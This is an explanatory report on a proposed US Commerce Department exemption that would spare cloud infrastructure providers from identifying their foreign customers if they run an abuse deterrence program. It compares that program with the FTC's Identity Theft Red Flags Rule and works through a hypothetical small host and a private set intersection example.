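# Abuse deterrence programs as an exemption from US cloud customer identification duties

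## The proposed duty to identify cloud customers and the origin of the exemption

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is a form of cloud computing in which a company rents out processing power, storage or networking, and customers run software of their choosing on it. On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, a "know your customer" duty like the one banks already have. A provider would be exempt from this duty if it ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" (abuse deterrence program) to detect, prevent and respond to abuse of its services, and the Secretary of Commerce judged the program adequate.

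Commerce appears never to have finalized the rule, so no provider has ever held such an exemption. The proposed text and two rounds of public comments remain, along with a disagreement about whether monitoring what customers do can substitute for knowing who they are. The exemption in the 2024 proposal goes back to one subsection of a January 2021 executive order.

### Why attackers rent servers

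People who break into computer networks need machines to host malicious software, send commands to the computers they have taken over, and store what they steal. Renting them is easy because the customer pays a modest fee instead of buying hardware, and someone else maintains the server. The Bureau of Industry and Security is the part of Commerce that handles export controls and related security rules. According to its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign actors had used American IaaS to steal intellectual property and sensitive data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure.

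For investigators, the ease of replacing a rented server is probably a bigger problem than its price. An attacker opens an account, carries out the operation, wipes the server and opens another account elsewhere. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice that preceded the proposal, described this pattern and concluded that it made foreign attackers extremely difficult to trace quickly. Account records might still identify the person, but they often contained little information. Commenters told Commerce in 2021 that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, although they normally required an email address and a payment method. An attacker can get a new email address for free and pay with a stolen card.

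A reseller holds an account with a large cloud provider and sells some or all of the capacity to its own customers. If investigators trace an attack to an American provider's server and serve a legal demand for the customer's details, the provider can name the reseller but may know nothing about the person who was using the machine. If the reseller is a foreign company that never asked its customers who they were, investigators can trace the user no further. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for extending identity checks to foreign resellers. It added that attackers' use of rented infrastructure made it harder for the government to identify victims and help them defend their networks.

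### Section 1(c) of Executive Order 13984

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. The emergency behind this order, over malicious cyber activity from abroad, dates from April 2015.

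Section 1 of the order instructed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who opened or maintained an account. Commerce was to set minimum standards for verification documents, the records providers would keep, and limits on other parties' access to those records, without placing an undue burden on providers. Section 2 covered "special measures", which were powers to prohibit or restrict accounts linked to a foreign jurisdiction with a significant number of abusers or to a foreign person with a pattern of abuse.

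Section 1(c) allows the Secretary, after consulting the heads of other agencies, to exempt any provider, or any type of account or lessee (the customer who rents), from the regulations issued under section 1. One ground for exemption is compliance with "security best practices to otherwise deter abuse of IaaS products," as the Department of Commerce quoted the order in 2021.

The word "otherwise" implies that best practices are another way to achieve the purpose of identity checks, so a provider that follows them need not also check identities. The power to exempt is also wider than the 2024 proposal might suggest, because the order presents compliance with best practices as only one possible ground for an exemption. However, the power covers only regulations issued under section 1, so an exempt provider would still have to obey any special measure under section 2.

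The order was meant to deter foreign attackers from using American infrastructure and to help investigate those who used it anyway, but the test in section 1(c) mentions only deterrence. A provider could pass it with excellent monitoring and still have no verified name to give an investigator. The later argument against having exemptions at all is based on this gap.

### The 2021 advance notice and its comments

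Commerce began by asking the public questions in an advance notice of 24 September 2021, which contained no draft rule and allowed a month for replies. One block of questions concerned section 1(c), much of which the order had left unsettled.

Commerce asked whether an exemption should last indefinitely or expire unless renewed. It asked which industry standards it could use to judge a provider, whether those standards were sufficient to deter foreign attackers, and how a framework of best practices could keep up with changing threats. It asked whether a provider could assess itself, and with what documents, or whether an independent third party should verify the claim. It also raised partial exemptions, under which a provider might skip the check when a customer opens an account but still have to carry out continuing checks afterwards.

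Commerce received 21 comments. Its 2024 proposal contains the only overview of them, which uses terms like "many", "some" and "others" instead of counts. Commerce reported that commenters broadly supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, though some expected capable attackers to evade any check. Others wanted a risk-based approach, in which each provider adjusts its checks to the threats it faces. Most agreed that the costs would be substantial and that Commerce should weigh them against the benefit to national security.

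Commenters disagreed about the exemption. Many hoped that Commerce would publish best practices that providers could adopt "in order to avoid compliance costs". Some urged Commerce to offer no exemptions, arguing that exemptions would defeat the purpose of the order. Others took a middle position and asked for a narrower rule that would apply only to the products foreign attackers used most. There are no figures for the size of each group, and twenty-one self-selected comments would be a poor measure of industry opinion anyway.

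The letter from BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, is an early example of the reasoning behind the requests for relief. *Cloud Service Providers Argue for ‘Risk-Based Approach’ To Prevent Abuse* (Friedman, 2021), an article in the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity, reported on the letter alongside comments from Microsoft and Google Cloud. BSA doubted that the benefits of the planned regulations would outweigh their costs. It argued that anyone able to launch attacks from American cloud servers, often with a foreign government's support, could also evade the collection of identity data.

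This argument against identity checks supports the exemption only if providers have another method that works better. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) argued that they do. It wrote that providers regularly disrupt malicious activity by monitoring continuously for anomalous behavior, detecting abuse and removing illicit accounts, whereas criminals can be assumed to give false names when they sign up. But the Chamber also conceded that more work was needed to reach an industry consensus on best practices for dealing with cloud abuse. This complicates the case for exempting providers that follow best practices, since the Secretary would need a settled set of practices to compare them against.

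BSA's argument is limited to attackers with state backing or comparable skill. It offers little evidence about less capable attackers, for whom a document check might be a real obstacle, or about whether forged papers and borrowed identities leave traces that investigators can use.

### What a provider without an exemption would have had to do

More than two years passed before Commerce published a draft. In the meantime, the exemption appeared in the national cybersecurity strategy. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of governments' cyber policies, Commerce was to propose requirements for providers and resellers, along with standards for deciding what "risk-based prevention approach is sufficient to qualify for an exemption." In 2023, a presidential advisory committee also reported on the abuse of American infrastructure. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive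 Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, which added to what Commerce had to include in the same rule.

The 2024 proposal turned section 1 of the 2021 order into specific duties. The central one was to maintain a customer identification program, which is a provider's written set of procedures for finding out who its customers are. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, a law firm's summary, describes the program as risk-based and notes that American resellers would need one too. A provider without an exemption would have had to:

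- collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses used to reach the account;
- verify the identity of foreign customers and of their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company that holds an account;
- keep the records for two years;
- certify to Commerce every year that the program was in place.

SIIA (2024), a trade association whose nearly 400 members include cloud providers, noted in its comment that providers had to verify customers before opening their accounts. This could cause a visible delay at sign-up for customers who expect a server as soon as they enter a card number. The rule on beneficial owners closed a loophole, since an attacker could otherwise register a shell company and present its genuine papers.

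Only foreign customers needed verification, but a provider cannot know which applicants are foreign without asking all of them for some information. In 2021, Commerce had asked whether a duty aimed at foreign persons would in practice extend to every customer. For a large provider with many American customers, identifying the foreign ones might be a considerable part of the work.

The broad definition of an IaaS product covered any product, including free trials, that supplies processing, storage, networks or other fundamental computing resources and lets the customer run software that is not predefined. Webmail and accounting services would normally fall outside it because they offer customers a fixed program, so the Consumer Choice Center (2024), a consumer advocacy group, overstated its reach in objecting that it "essentially means any cloud service". In 2021, some commenters had already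 asked Commerce to keep the definition narrow enough to exclude companies that sell only finished software or development platforms, while many others had wanted it as broad as possible to catch more attackers.

American providers would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers verified customers. Commerce could have inspected identification programs when it investigated foreign misuse of cloud services, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. An office that Commerce had set up within the bureau only in 2021 would have enforced the rule. The proposal also included procedures for the special measures and a duty, taken from Executive Order 14110, to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. In *Know Your Cloud Customer*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Egan, Simon and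 colleagues (2024) called the required programs "sweeping".

Commerce proposed an exemption from these duties, adopting the approach that many commenters had asked for in 2021, though without a ready-made list of practices. A provider would send the Secretary a written description of its program for deterring abuse. If the Secretary found that the program incorporated security best practices, the identification requirements would be lifted. The provider could apply for itself, for one type of account or lessee, or for a foreign reseller. Commerce told those who had wanted no exemptions that it had tried to allow them where they were warranted without giving up the goals of the order.

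In the same passage, Commerce invited suggestions for standards and best practices that could deter abuse. It had asked the public much the same question in 2021, so what counted as "best practices" was evidently still undecided when the draft came out. Commerce received far more comments this time, nearly 500 according to Friedman (2024) in *BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership*.

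### The present legal position

The proposal has lost part of its legal basis but keeps the part that supports the exemption. In January 2025, Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the direct authority for the AI training reports and for the reseller provisions drawn from that order. Executive Order 13984, the source of both the identification duty and the exemption, remains in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (24 March 2026) lists it among the measures taken under the 2015 emergency and extends that emergency for another year. Commerce could therefore still complete this part of the rule, but shows little sign of doing so soon. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 names three priority rules for the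 bureau, on exports of AI technology, copper tariffs and drones. The cloud rule is also absent from the pending, completed and withdrawn rules in a 2026 summary of Commerce's agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, although that summary covers only rules affecting international trade. Whether Commerce has formally withdrawn the proposal is unclear. For now, providers have no duties under it and cannot apply for the exemption.

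In November 2026 the bureau issued an interim final rule under export control law on remote access to advanced computing chips, in force since 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Since 2009 the bureau had taken the view that renting out computing capacity over the cloud fell outside export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position without fully reversing it. Data center operators will now have reason to find out where their largest customers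 are based. But the license requirement depends on the quantity of computing power and the nationality of the company that uses it, so an attacker who rents one small server under a false name, the case that Executive Order 13984 was meant to address, would fall far below the threshold.

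## What an abuse deterrence program had to contain

To be exempt from checking identities, a provider needed a program that met section 7.306(b) of the 2024 proposal. The Department of Commerce described the program mainly by its purpose, to detect, prevent and mitigate malicious cyber activity in the provider's accounts and those of its foreign resellers, and prescribed no particular software or technical standard. The program had to suit the provider's size, complexity and products, so a company renting out a few hundred small servers could have run a simpler one than a company with data centers on several continents.

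Programs were optional, since a provider could always verify identities instead. A provider that chose one would have organized it around "red flags", which Commerce defined as patterns of behavior or single acts that suggest malicious cyber activity may be taking place. A red flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at an account, but is far from proof. The provider had to decide which red flags mattered for its business, look for them, respond to the ones it found and keep the program up to date. Its managers also had to approve and supervise the program.

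### The five elements of section 7.306(b)

The work began with identifying the relevant red flags and writing them into the program. Commerce grouped its guidance on this under three headings.

- Risk factors are features of the business that make abuse more or less likely. Commerce listed the types of accounts a provider offers, how customers open and access them, how the provider monitors them, and its past experience of abuse.
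- Sources are the places where a provider learns about new warning signs, such as its own incidents, unpatched vulnerabilities, attack methods it has identified, and alerts from outside, including from the consortium of providers that Commerce had in mind.
- Categories are the kinds of warning sign. Commerce listed suspicious personal information or identity evidence, suspicious or anomalous activity on an account, and notices from customers, identity theft victims, the police or others about fraud, a hijacked account or a new vulnerability.

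The words "such as" introduce each of these lists, so the entries are only examples. A provider must identify the relevant red flags and include them. On a stricter reading, it would have to address all three headings but could choose what to put under each.

The provider also needed reasonable procedures for detecting the red flags it had adopted. These had to include "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics methods as feasible", meaning techniques for sharing and analyzing data without tying it to individual people more than necessary. Because of the words "as feasible", a provider that lacked the means would not have had to use these methods. Commerce did not specify how accurate detection had to be or how often a provider had to look for red flags.

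A provider then had to respond "appropriately" to what it found. The proposal gives nine responses that a provider "may" use:

- monitoring the account for evidence of malicious activity;
- contacting the customer;
- changing passwords or security codes;
- reopening the account under a new number;
- rejecting a request for a new account;
- closing or suspending an existing account;
- accepting only certain trusted methods of payment;
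- notifying law enforcement;
- deciding that the circumstances call for no response, or for a different one.

Providers would probably have used the last option most, because most warning signs have innocent explanations. It also makes the list open-ended, since a "different response" could be almost anything.

The provider had to update the program "regularly" as risks changed, but Commerce set no fixed interval. Its examples of relevant changes include new attack methods, new ways to detect them, new types of account, and business changes such as a merger or an arrangement with a foreign reseller.

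The rules on administration gave providers the least discretion. The board of directors, a board committee or a designated senior manager had to approve the first written version of the program, and one of them had to take part in overseeing, developing and running it afterwards. The provider also had to train staff "as necessary" and exercise "appropriate and effective oversight" of its resellers. At a small company with no board, the owner could presumably have approved the program and supervised it.

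Section 7.306(b) does not require providers to keep activity logs for a set period, although logs are often what investigators need most after an attack. On logging, Commerce only asked commenters whether better management of event logs was among the best practices that might justify an exemption.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb called the requirements "fairly stringent" in *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations on US* providers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group that represents hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, told Commerce that they were so extensive and vague that a program would probably be more of a burden than identity checks. The complaint about vagueness is easier to accept than the one about extent. Without the examples, the requirements would fit on a single page, but they use words such as "reasonable",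 "appropriate" and "effective" throughout, and a provider reading the proposal could not have told how much work would be enough.

### The Identity Theft Red Flags Rule as a model

Commerce appears to have adapted most of section 7.306(b) from the Red Flags Rule, an older rule that requires banks and many other lenders to run a written program for spotting signs of identity theft. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the version in title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the eCFR's *Identity Theft Rules* (2007) reproduces. Banking regulators have a parallel version, in the eCFR's *Identity Theft Red Flags* (2007). By 2024, the CFTC and SEC, which oversee derivatives and securities markets, had also issued their own versions with the same program elements.

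The two texts are too similar for the match to be a coincidence. Both define a red flag the same way, except for the harm it indicates. Both use the same four verbs (identify, detect, respond, update) in the same order, followed by the same four duties for administering the program. The table compares the details.

| Part of the program | Red Flags Rule and its guidelines | Commerce's proposal |
|---|---|---|
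| Harm that a red flag indicates | Identity theft | Malicious cyber activity |
| Risk factors | Four | The same four, plus how the provider monitors accounts |
| Categories of red flags | Five, including suspicious documents | Three, with documents and personal information combined |
| Suggested ways to detect | Verify identity at opening; authenticate customers and monitor transactions later | Privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics, as feasible |
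| Possible responses | Nine | Eight of the same nine in the same order, lightly reworded; trusted payment methods replace an item on debt collection |
| Reasons to update | Five | The same five, with foreign resellers added |
| Who approves the program | The board or a board committee; a senior manager where a creditor has no board | The board, a board committee or a senior manager |
| Outside parties to oversee | Service providers | Resellers |
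| Specific examples of red flags | 26 | None |

The lists have a slightly different legal status in the Red Flags Rule and the Commerce rule. The Red Flags Rule puts its duties in a short regulation and its lists of factors and responses in an appendix of guidelines. A business must consider the guidelines and include those that are appropriate. Commerce moved the lists into the regulation itself, which makes them look more like requirements than they are.

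The general structure transfers well to cloud services because providers already work in a similar way. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), a think tank report from the Institute for Security and Technology, divides current practice into screening at sign-up, detection and response. At sign-up, providers compare details such as IP address, location, email domain and payment information, and ask for more when these are inconsistent. They might ask an applicant to turn off a virtual private network, which hides their real location, or to hold up a government ID to a camera. Later they pay extra attention to new accounts, long-inactive accounts and accounts that resemble ones already caught in abuse. Microsoft funded part of the project, and the working group behind it consisted mostly of providers, so the report may describe large, careful companies more accurately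 than the cheapest hosts.

The list of responses fits cloud services less well than identity theft. In identity theft, the account often belongs to an honest person whom someone else is impersonating, and a new password and account number return control to the owner. With a rented server, the account holder may be the attacker. Reopening the account under a new number would then be useless, and contacting the customer would warn the attacker. In its best practices for hosting companies, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, an industry body, cautions against alerting fraudulent customers to the measures a host is taking (M3AAWG, 2015).

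The borrowed responses are still useful when an intruder has taken over an honest customer's server, which according to M3AAWG happens mostly because customers run outdated software. A host would therefore have to work out whether the customer was the attacker or the victim before choosing from Commerce's list, and the proposal contains no guidance on how to do this.

Banks also have better information for detecting fraud. Credit bureaus can tell a lender that an applicant has recently opened an unusual number of accounts, and such alerts are the first four of the 26 examples in the Red Flags Rule. Cloud hosts have no equivalent bureau, though the consortium might eventually have filled that gap. Unusual behavior is also harder to define on a server, because customers rent servers to run whatever they like. Kelly and Saade noted that attackers' accounts can sit idle for long periods or behave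 in ordinary ways. A member of their working group said that attackers' workloads were very light and that some ran on other companies' platforms, where the provider could not act.

There is some disagreement about how much providers can see. When discussing AI training, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that providers have no means of monitoring the workloads customers run on their servers. In the same comment, it said that providers have extensive experience with programs for detecting fraud and abuse. Both statements can be true if detection relies mainly on what a provider can observe without looking inside the server, such as sign-up details, payments, network traffic and complaints.

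The analogy is weakest for resellers. The "service provider" in the Red Flags Rule is a contractor that works for the bank, and the guidelines suggest that the bank require the contractor, by contract, to have procedures for detecting red flags. A reseller is a customer of the cloud provider and has customers of its own. As Kelly and Saade pointed out, resellers typically hold their customers' subscriber information but cannot see what those customers do on the servers. A reseller that wanted its own abuse deterrence program would presumably have to buy monitoring from the parent provider. Resellers can also sell to other resellers, and M3AAWG warned that each additional reseller may delay the handling of abuse.

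### What the Red Flags Rule meant for small firms

Enforcement of the Red Flags Rule started late, mostly because of the small businesses the rule covered. Congress ordered the rules in a 2003 law, and the FTC and the banking agencies published them in November 2007, according to the FTC (2018). The definition of a "creditor" was broad enough to include many small businesses, among them medical and legal practices. The FTC was due to begin enforcing the rules in November 2008. It delayed enforcement five times under pressure from Congress and health care organizations, the chiropractic trade publisher MPA Media reported.

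In October 2009 the House of Representatives voted unanimously to exempt health care, accounting and legal practices with twenty or fewer employees. The FTC (2009) then postponed enforcement until June 2010 because it did not want to start enforcing a regulation that Congress planned to replace.

The FTC had meanwhile tried to make compliance easier. The law firm Hunton's summary, *FTC Publishes Identity Theft Program Template for Low Risk Entities*, describes a form on which a low-risk business could record its red flags, choose ways to detect and respond to them, and explain how it would run the program. The completed form could serve as the written program.

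The dispute continued, and in December 2010 Congress passed the Red Flag Program Clarification Act, which narrowed the definition of a creditor. The rule could force small businesses to take costly measures in industries where identity theft posed little threat, according to a statement in the Congressional Record (2010). According to WilmerHale's *Red Flags Rule Scope Narrowed by Congress*, the new definition covers creditors that lend money, or that use consumer reports or supply information to credit bureaus in connection with credit. It excludes those that only advance money for expenses incidental to their own services.

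Congress changed which businesses needed a program but not what the program had to contain. The FTC (2021) put the number of firms the rule still covers at 164,591, with 99,830 classed as high-risk and 64,761 as low-risk. It estimated that the high-risk firms would spend 342,900 hours a year on paperwork, or about three and a half hours each.

The Red Flags Rule's main lesson for cloud hosts is that small firms fought it for two years even though it had always allowed a program "appropriate to the size and complexity" of the business. A likely reason is that each firm had to decide for itself how little was enough, and would learn whether it had guessed right only if a regulator investigated. Commerce copied this provision without adding a form or a separate track for low-risk providers. Its program was optional, but a small host that declined it would have had to verify identities instead.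 The host therefore could not avoid both duties, whereas many dentists and accountants eventually avoided the Red Flags Rule.

The argument for exempting those professionals is weaker for hosting companies. Identity thieves have little reason to target a dental practice's billing system, but small hosts sell what many abusers want. Spamhaus' *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012), a guide from an organization that tracks spam and malware, reported that abusive customers normally go for cheap virtual servers and cloud hosting with automated sign-up. A small staff is therefore a poor reason to assume that a host is at low risk.

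### An example: a burst of trial accounts

Suppose a host rents virtual servers to 4,000 customers and offers a free seven-day trial to anyone who enters a payment card. This hypothetical example shows how the elements of section 7.306(b) would have worked together.

The owner begins with the risk factors. Trials are free, open automatically and give the customer full control of a server within minutes. Of the 30 accounts the host closed for abuse over the past year, 22 had started as trials. One evening, 14 new trials open within 40 minutes, each under a different name and email address but all with the same card. The host does not store card numbers, but its payment processor returns the same code for the same card, so the host can easily see the match. The host then adds a red flag to its program for several trial accounts that share one payment source within a short time.

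The detection rule needs numeric thresholds, because software cannot act on "several" or "a short time". The host tests different thresholds against six months of past sign-ups to see what each would have flagged.

| Trials on one card within 24 hours | Alerts in six months | Alerts that involved abuse | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 70 | 8 | 62 |
| Three or more | 9 | 6 | 3 |

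The three false alarms at the higher threshold came from two web design agencies and a teacher setting up servers for a class. The lower threshold would have caught two more abusers but also raised 59 more false alarms. The host has one employee who handles abuse complaints part-time, so it chooses a threshold of three. A larger company with a dedicated team might reasonably choose two.

When a third trial appears on one card, the system responds by accepting the application without starting the server, and it blocks outgoing email from the two servers already running. In a burst of 14 applications, this leaves two restricted servers and 12 that have not started. An employee then checks the network traffic and any complaints. If the two servers are scanning other companies' networks for weaknesses, the host suspends them, rejects the other 12 applications, keeps its records and notifies the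 police, all without writing to the customer first. If the applicant is the teacher, the employee releases the servers and notes that no further response was needed. Most of these steps are on Commerce's list, and the restrictions on email and new servers would count as a "different response".

A month later, 12 trials arrive on 12 different cards, and the rule misses them. Outside complaints lead the host to the servers, where it finds that the customer registered the same login key for all of them. The host updates its program by adding shared login keys as a second red flag and no longer accepting prepaid cards for trials, a limited version of a practice that Kelly and Saade recommend for cloud services in general. The owner, who approved the first written version of the program, makes sure that support staff know about the new flag and what to tell a customer whose server is on hold.

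The program would still miss a patient attacker who opens one account with one stolen card and keeps the server quiet, but it stops a common kind of abuse using information the host already has. The repeated use of a card was informative whoever owned it, but the name on the card would have helped little. Spamhaus found that abusive customers usually pay with stolen cards or hijacked PayPal accounts, so the name would probably have led the host to a victim of theft.

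### Whether the program brings identity collection back in

The host in the example never asked for an identity document, but one of Commerce's three categories of red flags is the "presentation of suspicious personally identifiable information or identity evidence". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that Commerce was assuming providers ordinarily collect such information from their customers. If so, an exempt provider would face the same problems as one with a full customer identification program, and the exemption would lose its benefit.

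The proposal's wording does not support this reading. The coalition called the item a "risk factor" that a provider's procedures had to consider, but Commerce listed it after "such as" among the categories of red flags. A provider had to include the red flags relevant to its accounts, and forged passports are not relevant to a company that never asks for passports.

Personal information is also a much broader term than identity documents. It includes email addresses and payment details, which most providers already hold and which can look suspicious without further checks. One example in the Red Flags Rule is an address or telephone number that an unusually large number of other applicants have also given. A host can search its existing records for repeated addresses, which is far less than a customer identification program would have required.

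The comparison with the Red Flags Rule also favors Commerce. That rule's guidelines suggest that businesses detect red flags by collecting and verifying identifying information from new customers, and they cite the identification rules for banks as an example. Commerce followed the guidelines closely in most other places but left this suggestion out, probably because an exemption from identity checks would make little sense if it required them.

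The objection is stronger for a provider that chooses to include identity evidence in its program. The FTC tells businesses covered by the Red Flags Rule that if they have identified fake IDs as a red flag, they must have procedures to detect fake, forged or altered identification. Commerce's proposal likewise requires a provider to detect every red flag it adopts. A small host that copied all three categories into its program as a precaution could therefore have taken on a duty to examine documents.

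The Secretary of Commerce would have decided whether a program was robust enough, so a provider that left out one of only three listed categories might have worried that its program would fall short. M3AAWG's best practices, which the coalition helped to issue, recommend that hosts obtain "a complete client identity" when they vet customers. If Commerce had judged programs against best practices like these, it could have in effect required providers to collect identities without changing the text of the rule.

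That outcome was possible but far from certain. M3AAWG acknowledged that not all hosts would adopt all of its practices, and more recent advice is narrower. Several providers drafted the list in Kelly and Saade, which recommends additional evaluation for accounts with a higher risk of fraud. The list also mentions further proof of legitimacy as one possible response to abuse, but it does not recommend collecting identity documents from everyone.

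The coalition also asked Commerce for examples of red flags that a program should cover. Commerce had a precedent in the 26 optional examples attached to the Red Flags Rule. A similar list for cloud services, along with a statement that a provider could qualify without collecting identity documents, would have answered most of the objection.

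## How Commerce would grant, supervise and revoke an exemption

A provider with an abuse deterrence program would still have had to check customers' identities until the Secretary of Commerce made a finding that exempted it. Section 7.306 covers the application, the decision, the provider's duties afterwards and the end of the exemption.

A provider that chose to verify identities could have started without government approval. It would have written its customer identification program, certified to Commerce that the program met the requirements, and corrected any faults that an inspection later found. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked commenters whether it should approve these programs in advance, but it did not propose doing so. The exemption, by contrast, would have required a favorable government decision before it took effect, even though the bureau presented it as a way to reduce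 compliance burdens.

### From application to finding

Providers would have emailed written applications to an address that Commerce planned to announce in the final rule. The proposal contains no application form. The Secretary could have asked for more information and would then have had to consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, or their designees. Executive Order 13984 requires this consultation, but neither the order nor the proposal lets the four officials veto an exemption.

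The four other departments that Commerce would have consulted may well have had evidence it lacked. The Justice Department would know whether a provider had helped investigators after an attack, and intelligence agencies might know that a foreign group was renting the provider's servers. But consulting them about every application would probably have been slow.

The Secretary "may" make a finding for a provider that has a program, so even an excellent program gave a provider no right to an exemption. When a provider applied on behalf of a foreign reseller, the Secretary would have judged the reseller's practices.

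Paragraph (a) of section 7.306 also allows exemptions for types of account or lessee, but the application procedure covers only providers and foreign resellers. It is unclear how a provider would have requested an exemption for, say, accounts held by allied governments. The software trade association BSA (2024) suggested excluding lower-risk governments from the requirements, which paragraph (a) might have allowed.

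### The five factors

The Secretary would have based the finding on five factors:

- whether the size and complexity of the program suited the provider's products;
- whether the program could deter, detect and respond to red flags robustly enough;
- whether the provider oversaw its resellers effectively;
- how far the provider cooperated with law enforcement by supplying forensic information;
- whether the provider took part in the consortium for sharing abuse data.

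Section 7.306(b) already required a suitable program, a response to red flags and oversight of resellers. It did not require cooperation with law enforcement or membership in a consortium, so a provider could have met every requirement for a program and still been refused an exemption. Commerce did not weight the factors or say whether strength on one could offset weakness on another.

The hypothetical host from the previous section, with 4,000 customers and one part-time abuse employee, would have had trouble predicting the result. Its program is probably complex enough for its size. Its robustness is harder to judge, because the host deliberately chose a detection threshold that missed two abusers to avoid 59 false alarms. One reviewer might consider this sensible for a small staff, and another might object that the host let known abuse through.

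Suppose the host also has a reseller in Portugal with 200 customers. The proposal does not specify whether Commerce would have judged the host's oversight by its contract with the reseller, by how quickly the reseller acted on complaints, or by how much abuse continued. In its objections to the separate rules for foreign resellers, BSA argued that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems and so cannot tell whether it is making a good-faith effort to prevent misuse. The host would have faced the same difficulty in overseeing its Portuguese reseller.

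Paragraph (d) describes cooperation with law enforcement as voluntary and limits it to what other laws allow. A provider could have declined a request, but Commerce might then have counted the refusal against it. Commerce used this factor to bring investigation back into a test that the executive order had defined only in terms of deterrence. An exempt provider might not have a customer's verified name, but it could still supply server logs or payment records. The proposal does not specify how Commerce would treat a small host that had never received a request.

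### The consortium and privacy-preserving data sharing

Commerce expected providers to use a consortium to share what they learned about abuse, but the proposal did not name or create one, or specify who would pay for it. Under paragraph (c), members would develop the privacy-preserving methods that deterrence programs were supposed to use where feasible. They could first try these methods in a test environment run by industry or the federal government. The consortium would also give smaller providers tools and expertise.

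Joining a consortium was only one factor in the decision, so a provider could in principle have obtained an exemption without doing so. But paragraph (c) also requires providers to document in their programs how they would use the consortium's findings. A provider that applied before any consortium existed would have had nothing to document, and Commerce did not explain how it would treat such an application. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to name specific collaborative efforts that would count. A think tank was already studying how to set up a consortium, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024).

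The proposal defines privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics by four properties:

- Disassociability means processing data without linking it to individuals or devices more than the system needs.
- Predictability means that people can make reliable assumptions about how the system will process data.
- Manageability means being able to change, delete or selectively disclose particular pieces of data.
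- Confidentiality means keeping data within authorized limits on access and disclosure.

Commerce did not choose a technique. One possibility is private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest.

For example, suppose Provider A has closed three accounts for abuse and kept the login key that each customer had registered. Provider B wants to know whether any of its current customers use the same keys, but neither company wants to hand over its list. Both use the same public method to turn each key into a number, so identical keys produce identical numbers. A's numbers are 12, 31 and 45. B has thousands of customers, but this example uses only two, whose numbers are 31 and 58. Each company also chooses a secret multiplier, 7 for A and 11 for B.

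1. A multiplies its numbers by 7 and sends B the results: 84, 217 and 315.
2. B multiplies these by 11 and gets 924, 2,387 and 3,465.
3. B multiplies its own numbers by 11 and sends A the results: 341 and 638.
4. A multiplies these by 7 and returns 2,387 and 4,466 in the same order.
5. B finds 2,387 on both lists, so its first customer uses a key from an account that A closed.

The method works because multiplying by 7 and then 11 gives the same result as multiplying by 11 and then 7. B learns which of its customers matches, but A does not learn whether there was a match. Multiplication is too easy to reverse, so a real system would use a calculation that is easy to perform but impractical to undo, such as raising each number to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by a very large prime.

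B should treat the match as a red flag and look more closely at the account, since A may have closed the original one by mistake. If A discovers that it did, it needs a way to withdraw the entry, which is what Commerce meant by manageability. The method finds only exact matches, so an attacker who creates a new key for every account would avoid detection. A dishonest member could also cast suspicion on an innocent customer by submitting that customer's key. A consortium would therefore have needed rules on who could join and what members could submit, but Commerce proposed none.

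### What an exemption removed and what remained

An exemption would have spared a provider paperwork as well as identity checks. A provider with an identification program would have had to report its number of customers, its number of employees in cloud services, a list of its foreign resellers and details of foreign accounts it had not verified. BSA objected that some of this information, such as the number of customers, would do nothing to prevent attacks. An exempt provider would instead have sent an annual notice about its deterrence program.

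The exact scope of the exemption is uncertain because three paragraphs of section 7.306 list different sections of the rule.

| Section and subject | Paragraph (a) | Paragraph (b) | Paragraph (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.302: provider's identification program | Can be lifted | Lifted | Lifted |
| 7.303: foreign resellers' identification programs | Can be lifted | Lifted for each exempt reseller | Lifted for each exempt reseller |
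| 7.304: certifications and reports | Can be lifted | Lifted | Lifted |
| 7.305: compliance assessments | Can be lifted | Not listed | Lifted for an exempt provider |
| 7.307: special measures | Can be lifted | Not listed | Not listed |
| 7.308: AI training reports | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| 7.309: enforcement | Remains | Remains | Remains |

In the preamble explaining the rule, Commerce describes the exemption as covering sections 7.302 through 7.305. This supports paragraph (e) on compliance assessments but does not settle the question.

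Under paragraph (b), Commerce could have assessed an exempt provider whenever it thought attackers were likely to use the provider's services. It could then have recommended remedies or reviewed the provider's transactions under separate powers over technology supply chains. Under paragraph (e), Commerce could not have used the assessment process.

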